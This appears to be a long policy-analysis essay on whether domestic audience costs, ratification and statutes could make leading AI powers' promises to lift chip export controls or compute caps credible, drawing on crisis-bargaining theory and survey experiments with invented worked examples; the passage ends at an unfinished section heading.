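# Domestic ratification and audience costs as ways to bind leading AI powers to promised sunsets

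## Why a promise to lift AI restrictions is hard to believe

Governments can restrict artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling exports of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, or by limiting who may hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run it. Some researchers also want governments to cap the computing power a developer may use for training. A sunset is a date or event at which such a restriction ends unless someone acts to continue it. The leading AI powers, mainly the United States and China, are the states whose firms build the most capable AI or that control its key inputs. They may ask other countries to accept restrictions in exchange for a promised sunset.

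Foreign governments have few means of enforcing a promise to lift AI restrictions against a stronger state. Audience costs and ratification both rest on the expectation that voters, legislators or judges in that state will hold its leader to the promise. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding; a US president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present consent.

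### The bargain

States that trail in AI accept limits on the chips they buy, the model weights they hold or the computation they use for training, and the leaders promise that the limits will end. The trailing states make their sacrifice immediately, but the leaders don't have to make theirs until the limits are due to end.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a detailed agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which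 cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also control exports of AI chips and of the inputs for making them. Other states would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and might face sanctions if they refused. The halt would have no set end date and would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades.

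A promise to lift export controls is harder to believe than a promise to lift a common cap on AI training. A common cap also binds the leaders, and Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up the American lead. A leader therefore loses something every year the cap stays in force. Under export controls, the leading state's own developers keep training while foreign buyers go without. Its chip sellers lose revenue, but delay does its government little other harm.

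### How the leader's incentive changes

Economists call this problem time inconsistency: the best plan to announce is no longer the best plan to carry out when the time comes. Suppose a leading state promises that its chip controls will end in five years. The promise requires nothing of it yet and wins the followers' consent. Five years later, the followers have already gone without the chips, whether or not the leader keeps its word. Lifting the controls would now help competitors, while another year of delay would preserve the lead. The followers can foresee this, so they discount the promise and may refuse the bargain or demand compensation up front. The leader also loses, since it cannot win consent with a promise nobody believes, and this gives it a reason to bind itself.

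*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. It defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the state will uphold; game theorists add that upholding it must be rational when the time comes. Two of the obstacles the paper describes also apply to sunsets. The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that AI has since made much richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that officials leave office or change their minds, so a sincere promise made now is weak evidence of what a later government will want.

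They conclude that reputational costs are probably too small to make such a promise credible on their own, but they consider an extreme case in which AI gives one country lasting dominance over all others. Much less is at stake in whether a particular chip goes on sale, so smaller costs could outweigh the benefit of breaking a sunset.

A remark by President Trump in November 2026 illustrates the type shift problem. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that he told Fox News that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China "in two years or three years", once newer chips had overtaken them, and that he qualified this with "if I were here". His term ends in January 2029, between those two dates. Kommersant's *Трамп* reports that on 30 November he told reporters that China should not have access to Blackwell. The two statements are compatible,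 because he had only spoken of selling the chips once they were obsolete. Nobody can show that such a loose forecast has been broken, and a buyer who waits for it gets a product that the seller no longer values highly.

### Ways to break the promise

When the promised date arrives, the government can announce that the restriction stays. Everyone can see this form of reneging, so a domestic audience is better placed to punish it than the other forms, which are harder to see.

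A government could keep a restriction past its promised sunset through a series of short extensions, without any single one looking like a broken promise. The US–China trade truce shows how short extensions work, although there the two governments extended relief from restrictions. At Busan in October 2025, they agreed to suspend various tariffs and export controls for a year. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that when the year ran out, China's commerce ministry prolonged its part only until 10 January 2027, while US officials complained that Beijing had not fully implemented its Busan commitments. A truce has the opposite default from a sunset, since its restrictions come back if nobody acts. But a government could extend a restriction in the same way, two months at a time, citing the other side's conduct.

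Redefinition keeps the end date or end condition but changes what it applies to. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could alter the categories of forbidden research, and the parties could move the computing thresholds after the agreement took effect. They have good reason to allow this, since better algorithms make a fixed threshold steadily more permissive. They also want few parties involved in modifying the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly, and they make the United States and China the first members of its governing council. A follower would have to trust those two governments to use the power only for technical upkeep.

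Finally, a government can end one restriction and write another. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips that formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of chip export controls that BIS had already said it would not enforce. The same rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It also imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips bound for data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. The title of Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) presents the new rule as a continuation of the old one.

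The episode shows how much room there is for dispute over how to characterize a new rule, though it broke no sunset promise, because BIS had not made one to those five countries. BIS (2026) presented the measure as a way to stop companies circumventing existing restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the measure violated understandings between the two presidents. A voter without time to read either text cannot easily tell who is right.

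### When keeping the promise pays

Three devices might bind a leader to a sunset. A public pledge to end the restriction exposes the leader to the audience's anger if it continues. A ratified treaty makes the promise an international obligation, with the legislature's consent. A statute writes the end date into domestic law, so a government that wants to continue the restriction must find another legal basis or persuade the legislature to act.

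One inequality can hold the costs that these devices are supposed to raise. It is a shorthand for the argument and comes from no published model. A government keeps its promise if

v·a + l + m + r ≥ B

B is what the government gains by keeping the restriction past its sunset. The other terms weigh against keeping it: a is the punishment that the domestic audience would inflict for a breach, v is the chance that the audience notices the breach and blames the leader for it, l is the burden of the legal steps needed to escape the promise, m is the pressure from firms that lose by the restriction, and r is the harm from the foreign response. All the terms refer to their values on the day the promise falls due, whatever anyone expected when the leader made it.

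In an invented example, keeping a chip restriction is worth B = 100 to the government, and full public punishment would lower its payoff by a = 60. The government can openly refuse to lift the restriction, or it can let the old rule lapse and write a new one with the same effect.

| Way of reneging (all figures invented) | v | v·a | l | m | r | Total cost | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | 0.9 | 54 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 119 | 100 |
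| New rule under another name | 0.3 | 18 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 68 | 100 |

Open refusal would cost the government more than it gains, but a new rule that disguises the breach would cost less than it gains, so the government writes the new rule. The values of m and r are the same in both rows on the assumption that exporters and foreign ministries read regulations closely whatever their titles, while most voters do not. To bring the cost of the disguised breach up to 100, v would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.83. If AI progress raised B to 150, the government would gain even from open refusal. A government will look for the least costly way to break its promise, so a device that blocks only open refusal does little to secure that promise.

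Adding the terms is a simplification, since a loud foreign protest can alert voters and raise v. A more serious problem is that a may not be positive. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. If voters applauded the breach, a would be negative and publicity would make breaking the promise more attractive.

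Events in November 2026 suggest how unsteady the remaining terms are. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a chipmaking material, and its mineral controls helped push Washington into retreat during the 2025 trade war. Few states could threaten a response of that size. Yet when BIS issued its new chip rule, Beijing first warned of countermeasures, then on 24 November extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Pressure from companies was just as unsteady. Nvidia lost influence in Congress, according to Bloomberg, when its chief executive Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, was forced out, but he had the job back by 23 November.

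### Exit clauses in earlier treaties

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the provisions for ending treaties on comparable dangers. The arms treaties it covers are the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, both between Washington and Moscow, as well as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention. The environmental treaties are the Paris Agreement and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol.

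None of these arms control treaties sets out criteria that would end the whole treaty once met, though some have expiry dates. START ran for 15 years with a possible five-year extension, and its successor New START ran for ten with at most five more. The negotiators worried mainly about states leaving before a treaty had achieved its purpose. Several treaties let a party withdraw over "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause.

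A withdrawal clause does little for a follower in an AI bargain built on export controls. Leaving a shared cap would restore the follower's freedom to train models, but leaving an export-control arrangement would not get it any chips, because the leader would still decide whether to sell them.

Finke recommends a five-year term for a limit on training computation. During that term, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on conditions by the end of the term, they could agree to extend by two years or else terminate. Any party could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the time that the fastest data-centre construction project so far has taken. The five-year term is less of a sunset than it first appears, because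 if the parties do accept a set of conditions, the limit loosens when those conditions are met rather than on a set date.

Finke acknowledges that a fixed date has weaknesses. Developers confident of expiry could spend the final stretch preparing to scale up, and anyone with a stake in renewal would know exactly when to lobby. He still rates a date high on verifiability and precedent. He thinks the parties would want an exit condition to be accurate above all, meaning that it should track whether the risk has really fallen, then to preserve sovereignty, and then to be verifiable. That order suits a leading state that worries mainly about the danger of AI. A follower whose main fear is that the promised end will keep being postponed would probably put verifiability first, because an unmistakable trigger raises v. The ranking matters even more under Finke's assumption that the great powers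 comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Whether anyone has promised a sunset

Public accounts of the US–China talks up to late November 2026 mention neither a sunset on AI restrictions nor any agreed limits on AI development that a sunset could end. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments had agreed in September to a dialogue that would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would use it to swap methods for testing advanced models before release and to open a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed at their meeting in China later that month that humans must always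 take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so domestic audiences have no text of this agreement to hold either leader to.

Unilateral American measures don't promise an end date either. BIS named none when it announced the November rule. The AI Overwatch Act, which had reached the final negotiations over the annual defence bill, would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, which sets a minimum duration but no end date. The trade truce does contain one dated item on technology exports. Ma (2026) noted in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Washington had prolonged its suspension of a rule extending export controls to affiliates of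 blacklisted companies. If that suspension lapses, the rule comes back. Finke's five-year term is the closest of these to a promised sunset, but he proposed it in a workshop paper, without any government's backing.

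## How a public pledge can tie a leader's hands

In the inequality v·a + l + m + r ≥ B, a public pledge works through a, the punishment a domestic audience would inflict for breaking it. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a leader can gain by inviting such punishment. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that negotiators can strengthen their position by giving up the freedom to retreat. An army that has burned the bridge behind it cannot fall back, and an enemy who knows this must expect it to fight. A leader who publicly promises to stand firm can still retreat, but would be punished for it at home.

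### A contest in front of two audiences

Fearon (1994) modeled this idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. Two states want the same prize, such as territory. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, which here means holding out while the public confrontation continues. If either attacks, both get their payoffs from war. A leader who backs down loses the prize to the other and incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the confrontation has lasted.

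In the simplest case, both leaders know everything about each other. Suppose that each would lose 60 by going to war, and that the audience cost rises by 20 a month for North's leader and by 10 a month for South's. After three months, North's leader would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, and from then on would rather fight. South's leader reaches that point only after six months. South's leader can foresee that North's will soon prefer fighting to backing down, and that waiting only raises the penalty for retreating, so South gives way at once. North takes the prize without a confrontation because the penalty its voters would impose for a retreat grows faster.

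In Fearon's full model, each leader knows what war would cost his own side but can only guess what it would cost the other. As the contest escalates, the leaders who dread war most back down, until any leader still holding out would rather fight than bear the accumulated audience cost. Suppose that each side's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, that the prize is worth 45 to each, and that audience costs rise as before. In the model, the contest then ends at three months, when the audience cost has reached 60 for North and 30 for South. The table gives the other side's estimate of the chance that a leader still holding out will never back down.

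| Point in the confrontation (figures invented) | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 60% | 30% |
| Just after it begins | 60% | 43% |
| After one month | 73% | 62% |
| After two months | 87% | 81% |
| After three months | 100% | 100% |

South's chance jumps at the start because 30 per cent of the possible South leaders give way immediately, and those who stay are on average more determined. More bluffers on both sides drop out each month. Over the whole contest, South backs down in about 63 per cent of cases and North in 19 per cent, and the remaining 18 per cent end in war.

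Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that publicly known differences in military strength or interests have no direct effect once the crisis has begun. He expected democracies to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states, although later researchers have found audiences that matter in autocracies too.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

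A leader can also show determination by spending money. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished between tying hands, which creates audience costs that the leader suffers only if they fail to follow through, and sinking costs, which means spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. One act often does both, since mobilisation is expensive and also commits the leader in public.

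*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with figures, multiplied by 100 here. A defender holds something that a challenger may attack. A determined defender values it at 300 and a half-hearted one at 80. Either has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, at a cost of 150, win or lose. War is therefore worth 30 to the determined defender and minus 102 to the half-hearted one, which would rather surrender the object and get 0. All challengers attack a defender they know to be half-hearted, but only 60 per cent attack one they know to be determined.

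A half-hearted defender that posed as determined would keep the object 40 per cent of the time, which is worth 32 to it. A determined defender that sinks costs must therefore spend 32 to be believed, because a half-hearted one would then gain nothing by imitating it. A determined defender can instead tie its hands with a public pledge to fight that it would lose about 53 by abandoning. A half-hearted imitator would have to abandon the pledge in the 60 per cent of cases where the challenger attacks, so its expected loss would also be 32, cancelling the gain. The determined defender never suffers this loss, because it fights when attacked. It ends up with 138 on average, compared with 106 if it sinks costs.

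An audience cost of 53 shows which defender is determined. An audience cost above 102 would make even a half-hearted defender determined, because after making the pledge it would rather fight than retreat. Fearon warned that although tying hands gives leaders a better result on average than sinking costs, it can lock them into wars they would otherwise have avoided.

### From threats to promises

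Fearon's 1997 distinction covers commitments as well as threats, but his models are about fighting and backing down. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a leader may lose nothing by tying their hands to it. To keep a sunset promise, however, a government has to give up the restriction, even if it is still valuable. Voters also have less reason to be angry about a broken sunset promise, because the leader keeps an advantage over a rival instead of backing down. A crisis keeps a pledge in the news, whereas little may happen in public in the years before a sunset unless the leader repeats the promise.

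A second invented example shows what a pledge can still do. The followers' consent is worth 50 to a leading government. A sincere government expects the restriction to be worth only 20 to it when the sunset arrives, while an insincere one expects 100. A government that makes no pledge gets 0. One that pledges and keeps its word gets 50 minus the value of the restriction. One that pledges and breaks its word gets 50 minus the cost of the breach, which is the whole left-hand side of the inequality. These payoffs assume that the followers accept the pledge.

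| Cost of breaking the pledge | Sincere government (restriction worth 20) | Insincere government (restriction worth 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pledges and breaks its word: 40 | Pledges and breaks its word: 40 |
| 30 | Pledges and keeps its word: 30 | Pledges and breaks its word: 20 |
| 60 | Pledges and keeps its word: 30 | Makes no pledge: 0 (breaking it would give −10) |
| 120 | Pledges and keeps its word: 30 | Makes no pledge: 0 (keeping it would give −50) |

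If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 30, both the sincere and the insincere government make it, and followers who cannot tell them apart may well refuse the bargain. If the penalty is 60, only the sincere government pledges. An insincere government that had pledged would still break its promise, because it would gain 100 by doing so, but it does not pledge in the first place because the consent it would win is worth less than the penalty it would later face. A pledge can therefore identify a sincere government even when the penalty is too small to make an insincere one keep its promise.

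This works only if the government's interests don't change. Suppose AI advances quickly and the restriction turns out to be worth 100 to the sincere government instead of the 20 it expected. It would now break a promise it meant to keep if the breach cost were 60, but not if it were 120. Followers who worry about a change of government or circumstances need the higher cost.

Sinking costs works badly here. With no later penalty, an insincere government would gain 50 from the pledge, while a sincere one that kept its word would gain 30, so any payment large enough to deter the insincere government would also deter the sincere one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) describes an alternative called reducible costs, in which the government pays now but can recover the payment by keeping its word. For a sunset, this could be a deposit with a third party, returned when the restriction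 ends. A deposit of 60 would separate the two governments just as an audience cost of 60 does, without relying on voters to impose the penalty. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low, while the other kinds of signal helped only when their costs were high. But the power shift problem also applies to a deposit, because its size is fixed in advance.

### What the audience has to do

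Tomz models the theory as a short game. A leader challenges a rival over a prize, and the rival either concedes or resists. If the rival resists, the leader must fight or back down, and d is how much the reaction at home would hurt him if he backed down. He fights if he expects fighting to hurt less than d. Likewise, a leader who promised a sunset lifts the restriction if he expects that to hurt less than the reaction at home to breaking his promise. d holds a leader to his word only if four things are true of the audience.

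A public pledge can tie a leader's hands only if people notice when the leader breaks it. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), estimated audience costs for 125 countries and found that a free press can raise them considerably. But even a free press has trouble spotting a breach disguised as a new rule.

Citizens must also object when a leader breaks a pledge. Tomz describes three scholarly views of how citizens react when a leader makes a threat and then backs down. Some scholars expect disapproval. Others expect indifference, either because citizens accept bluffing as a sensible tactic or because they care only about how the crisis ended. Still others think citizens reward the leader for trying. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that democracies with an interstate rival had audience costs roughly as low as those of autocracies with legal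 provisions for removing the executive, such as China. They suggest that voters give leaders some leeway against a rival. Voters may therefore tolerate a broken sunset promise if keeping it would benefit a rival.

For a public pledge to bind a leader, the audience must be able to punish the leader for breaking it, through an election, a party or a legislature, and the leader must care about being punished. A president who will leave office before the sunset risks little by promising it.

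Finally, foreign governments must know all this. Suppose that in Tomz's game the leader would lose 0.5 by fighting and 0.8 by backing down, but the rival believes the leader would lose only 0.2 by backing down. The rival thinks the threat is a bluff and resists, and the leader goes to war. With a sunset, the same mistake would lead followers to turn down a promise that the leading state would have kept. The leader must also expect the punishment, or it cannot influence his decision.

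### Why voters might object

Voters may dislike a leader who says one thing and does another. This would be the most useful motive for enforcing a sunset, because it doesn't depend on who benefits from the promise. A voter who cares about consistency should object to a broken promise to Beijing as much as to one made to Tokyo.

Concern for the country's reputation is less dependable. If a leader backs down from a threat, voters may fear that nobody will believe the country's next one. After a broken sunset, they may fear instead that nobody will accept the country's next bargain, but this matters only to voters who expect to need more bargains with the same partners. A leader can also claim that the other side cheated first, which may even make the extension look firm.

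A broken commitment may also suggest that the leader is incompetent, since a capable one would not have promised something he couldn't deliver. With AI, leaders can easily answer this charge by saying that the technology moved faster than anyone had predicted and that keeping to the old date would have been foolish.

Other voters care about the policy, not the promise. Workers at a chip company may want exports to resume, and people who fear Chinese military power may want the controls to stay. Both groups would judge the leader by what he did with the restriction whether or not he had promised to end it, so the pledge adds no pressure from them. When such pressure comes from firms, it belongs under m.

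### When stronger audience costs backfire

In Fearon's model a leader always does better with a more punishing audience. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, changed one assumption and got a different result. In his version some leaders are stubborn from the start and never back down, whatever a war would cost, for instance because they are sure that domestic institutions would not ratify a retreat. The others may imitate them for as long as it pays. If the stakes are otherwise equal, the state with the more punishing audience has the advantage only when

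value of the prize ÷ cost of war > z ÷ (1 − z)

where z is the chance that a leader is stubborn.

If the prize is worth 50, a war would cost 100, and audience costs again rise by 20 a month for North and 10 for South, the left-hand side is 0.5. The only side that ever gives way at the outset therefore changes from South to North when z reaches one third. For example, South gives way at the outset in 40 per cent of cases if z is 20 per cent, and North does so in 30 per cent of cases if z is 40 per cent.

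The reversal happens because holding out is worth the rising audience cost only if the other side is likely enough to quit. North's cost rises faster, so North will hold out only against a South that is likely to quit soon. If South fails to quit, North quickly concludes that South is stubborn. When stubborn leaders are common, North reaches this conclusion before its audience cost has grown large enough to make war preferable to retreat, and it gives up. Özyurt shows that the harm comes from how fast the cost grows, and that a cost that is high from the beginning always helps.

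A dispute over whether a sunset is due could turn into such a contest. A leader who declares every week that national security requires the restriction would build up an audience cost for lifting it, in addition to any remaining audience cost for breaking the old pledge.

Moderate audience costs can also do harm. Sawada and colleagues show that when a defender cannot create audience costs large enough to stop bluffing, it may be better off if the largest cost it can create is lower. A moderate penalty doesn't stop a half-hearted defender from bluffing and only increases its loss when a challenger calls the bluff. Challengers know the pledge may be empty, so they test it more often, and sometimes they face a determined defender and end up at war. The pledge with a breach cost of 30 in the sunset example has a similar weakness, because followers learn little from a promise that an insincere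 government would also make.

Sawada and colleagues suggest that a state could commit by law, before it knows how much it will care about a dispute, to a rule for revealing this later through costly public actions. It would still be free to fight or back down. A leading AI power that promises a sunset also doesn't know how much the restriction will be worth to it at the end. A comparable law might require the government to take a costly and visible step well before the sunset date if it intended to renew the restriction. Sawada and colleagues are more sceptical about committing a state in advance to create audience costs, because they find it hard to imagine a law that would oblige a government to make certain public statements and no others.

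Higher audience costs may also make a state more aggressive. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco fitted a model of repeated disputes to monthly records of threats and fighting between 1993 and 2007. When they raised the audience costs of one country in a pair in the model, that country started more disputes in 81 per cent of cases, because it expected to stand firm and its opponent to back down. But raising both countries' audience costs equally made peace more likely in 80 per cent of pairs, because each became warier of challenging the other. The first result suggests a risk for followers in an AI bargain, because voters who would hold a leading power to its promise to lift restrictions might also hold it to its threats, including a threat to sanction states that refuse to accept the restrictions.

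## Do voters punish leaders who back down?

Most research on this question concerns leaders who publicly threaten to use force, then do nothing when the opponent resists. In survey experiments, voters think less of such leaders. But political scientists who have searched the histories of real crises have found hardly any sign that leaders feared or suffered this reaction. Each kind of evidence has its own weaknesses, so neither gives a reliable value for a, the punishment for breaking a pledge.

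### Experiments with invented crises

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, presented what he called the first direct evidence of audience costs. In 2004, a representative sample of 1,127 American adults read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Half then read that the president stayed out, and the other half that he threatened the attacker but did not follow through. In both versions the attacker conquered its neighbour. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so the empty threat should explain any sizeable difference in opinion. When the president stayed out, 33 per cent disapproved of how he had handled the crisis, compared with 49 per cent when he made an empty threat. Tomz also varied the attacker's strength, motives and political system, and whether the invasion would harm the United States, so that the result would not depend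 on one kind of crisis.

Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz found voters punished leaders more for backing down once fighting had begun, but no more after a show of force than after a verbal threat alone. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which leaders raise their audience costs step by step before any fighting.

Trager and Vavreck therefore varied the president's words. In late 2006 they gave 10,400 Americans a story much like Tomz's. In one version the president said the United States would not tolerate the invasion, and in another he said the US military would protect the smaller country. In October 2008 they repeated the experiment with 2,500 people and added versions in which the United States won or lost a war that killed more than 4,000 Americans.

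| What the president did | Approval, 2006 | Approval, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Said the country would stay out, and stayed out | 40% | 35% |
| Gave a vague warning, then backed down | 25% | not tested |
| Promised military protection, then backed down | 16% | 24% |
| Promised military protection, fought and lost | not tested | 40% |
| Promised military protection, fought and won | not tested | 55% |

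In 2006, the president lost 15 points for backing down from the vague warning and 24 for backing down from the specific promise. If sunset pledges work the same way, a promise to end controls on a named chip by a named date would expose a leader to more punishment than Trump's loose forecast about Blackwell sales. But leaders choose the wording and can keep it vague.

The penalty for backing down from the specific promise was 24 points in 2006 but only 11 in 2008. Trager and Vavreck caution that small differences in how they framed the two stories make the results hard to compare. If small differences in framing can change the penalty that much, no single figure from these surveys can serve as an estimate of the penalty for breaking a promised sunset on chip exports.

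The 2008 results also show why the size of an audience cost doesn't settle what a leader will do. A president who had promised protection did better by fighting and losing than by backing down, so the promise tied his hands. With a sunset, the comparison could go the other way. For example, 45 per cent of voters might approve of a leader who kept a chip control without ever having promised to lift it, 30 per cent if he broke such a promise, and 25 per cent if he kept the promise and lifted the control. Compared with never having made the promise, breaking it would lower his approval by 15 points, but keeping it would lower his approval by 20. The voters' liking for the control adds to B in the inequality.

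A leader's party may affect how much support he loses by keeping the promise. Trager and Vavreck found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in the basic penalty for backing down, but voters judged decisions for peace and war partly by the president's party. Among independents in the 2008 experiment, 65 per cent disapproved of a Democratic president who stayed out of the conflict and 23 per cent of a Republican who did the same, though these figures are rough because the comparison included only 47 people. The much larger 2006 sample showed a similar pattern. Republican support in Congress raised approval of a Democratic president who stayed out by 9 points, while Democratic support raised a Republican's by only 2. Trager and Vavreck reason that voters learn more from politicians who act against their party's reputation. By that logic, a president known as a hawk on China could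 lift chip controls with less political damage than one known as a dove, who would need hawks in Congress to vouch for him.

### What voters are punishing

The two presidents in Tomz's experiment differ in more than consistency, since only one of them threatened to use force. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue that voters can punish a leader for threatening force in the first place, which they call a belligerence cost, as well as for saying one thing and doing another. They designed an experiment to separate these two kinds of punishment.

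Voters who dislike military threats punish a leader as soon as he makes one. This belligerence cost is a sunk cost, so it doesn't tie his hands. If, say, 6 of Tomz's 16 points came from these voters, only the other 10 would give the president a reason to keep his word. A sunset pledge has a similar weakness when voters see the promise itself as a concession to a rival. They would punish the leader as soon as he made it, and breaking it later might even win some of them back.

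Trager and Vavreck's results give some reason to think that belligerence costs are modest in the United States. The president in their scenarios won the highest approval when he threatened the attacker and the attacker withdrew. But success may have outweighed any dislike of the threat.

Voters may also care more about a leader's competence than about whether he keeps his word. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, argue that the stories used in earlier surveys mix up different kinds of audience cost. In a 2019 Duck of Minerva piece, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, one of the two argues that audiences mind a leader's apparent incompetence more than his handling of the country's reputation, and that existing research therefore overestimates audience costs. His example is North Korea, which advanced its nuclear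 programme despite American threats. That case is weak evidence about American voters, since a government may have many reasons to ignore a threat.

Voters seem to care somewhat about consistency. In the *Backing Out or Backing In* experiment, presidents lost support when they entered a conflict after promising to stay out, though less than when they failed to carry out a threat.

### The histories of real crises

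In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis. They found hardly any, partly, they argue, because leaders rarely make threats that could trap them. They cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that committed a leader to something he was not already committed to. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified grave consequences, because they wanted to keep the option of backing down until they knew how much risk the opponent would take.

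A leader who has made a vague threat can argue that the opponent did not do what he warned against, or that he has already responded in a milder way, for example by boycotting the opponent's Olympic Games. Trager and Vavreck tested an excuse in which the president said that force was not in the American interest at the time and that he would use diplomacy to make the invader withdraw. The excuse did not reduce the penalty. Their finding may be compatible with Snyder and Borghard's, because that president had first made a specific promise, while the leaders Snyder and Borghard describe had usually left themselves a loophole. Followers in an AI bargain would therefore have reason to press for specific wording, since a promise to lift controls "when conditions allow" would give the leader a ready excuse for keeping them.

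Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what he said. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, but in those the public already favoured a hard line, so it is hard to tell whether voters resented the broken word or the soft policy. Tomz, by contrast, had argued that audience costs should be larger when the public has good reasons to be dovish. If Snyder and Borghard are right, a sunset pledge would add little pressure of its own.

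Their next argument is less damaging to sunsets. Voters who care about national honour may punish a leader for giving way to an opponent even if he never threatened anything. Schelling compared this to the game of chicken, in which a player who publicly declines the challenge has already lost. The surveys partly support this, since a third of Tomz's respondents disapproved of a president who simply stayed out. If voters would punish a leader anyway, an empty threat adds less to the punishment. But few voters would feel dishonoured by a chip control that their government had never promised to lift, so any anger over a broken sunset would come mostly from the promise.

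### What the other side sees

Snyder and Borghard also doubt that authoritarian governments understand a democracy's threats as the theory requires. Fearon used President Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba to illustrate audience costs, and on his theory the speech should have convinced the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that Kennedy could not retreat. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, cite the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics.

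Takei and colleagues then tested whether ordinary people in a threatened country understand audience costs, the approval a foreign leader loses at home by backing down. In October 2025 they recruited 1,404 Americans online to read about a dispute in 2035 between the United States and an unnamed Country A over an American military base. In some versions the leader of Country A threatened to remove the base by force, but in every version the United States kept the base and Country A did not attack. Respondents judged whether the people of Country A would approve of their leader's conduct. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The drop was 27.1 points when Country A was a democracy and 30.0 points when it was a dictatorship, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

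The threat also made an attack seem more likely, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship. Respondents gave these estimates before learning how the crisis ended. Takei and colleagues conclude that leaders of both kinds can tie their hands. They also mention earlier experiments in which Chinese and Russian citizens appeared to impose audience costs.

Their question about approval doesn't cover what disapproval would do to the leader. Respondents could believe that a dictator's subjects would be just as disappointed as a democracy's voters and still think him safer in office. In 2006, Tomz asked British members of parliament whether the leader of a democracy or a dictator was more likely to lose power after backing down. Of the MPs, 46 per cent chose the leader of a democracy, 32 per cent chose the dictator, and 22 per cent saw no difference. Some of them pointed out that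 a dictator has nobody to share the blame with, relies on looking strong, and may be killed if he falls.

Tomz and three students also gave 47 of these politicians a version of his crisis scenario with a British prime minister. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59 per cent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. Politicians seem to expect the reaction that surveys find among voters, although with so few participants the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points. None of this evidence shows what an official in Beijing would conclude from a US president's pledge about chips, because the official would have years of observations of that president to go on, while respondents had only a paragraph.

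### Retreats that never happened

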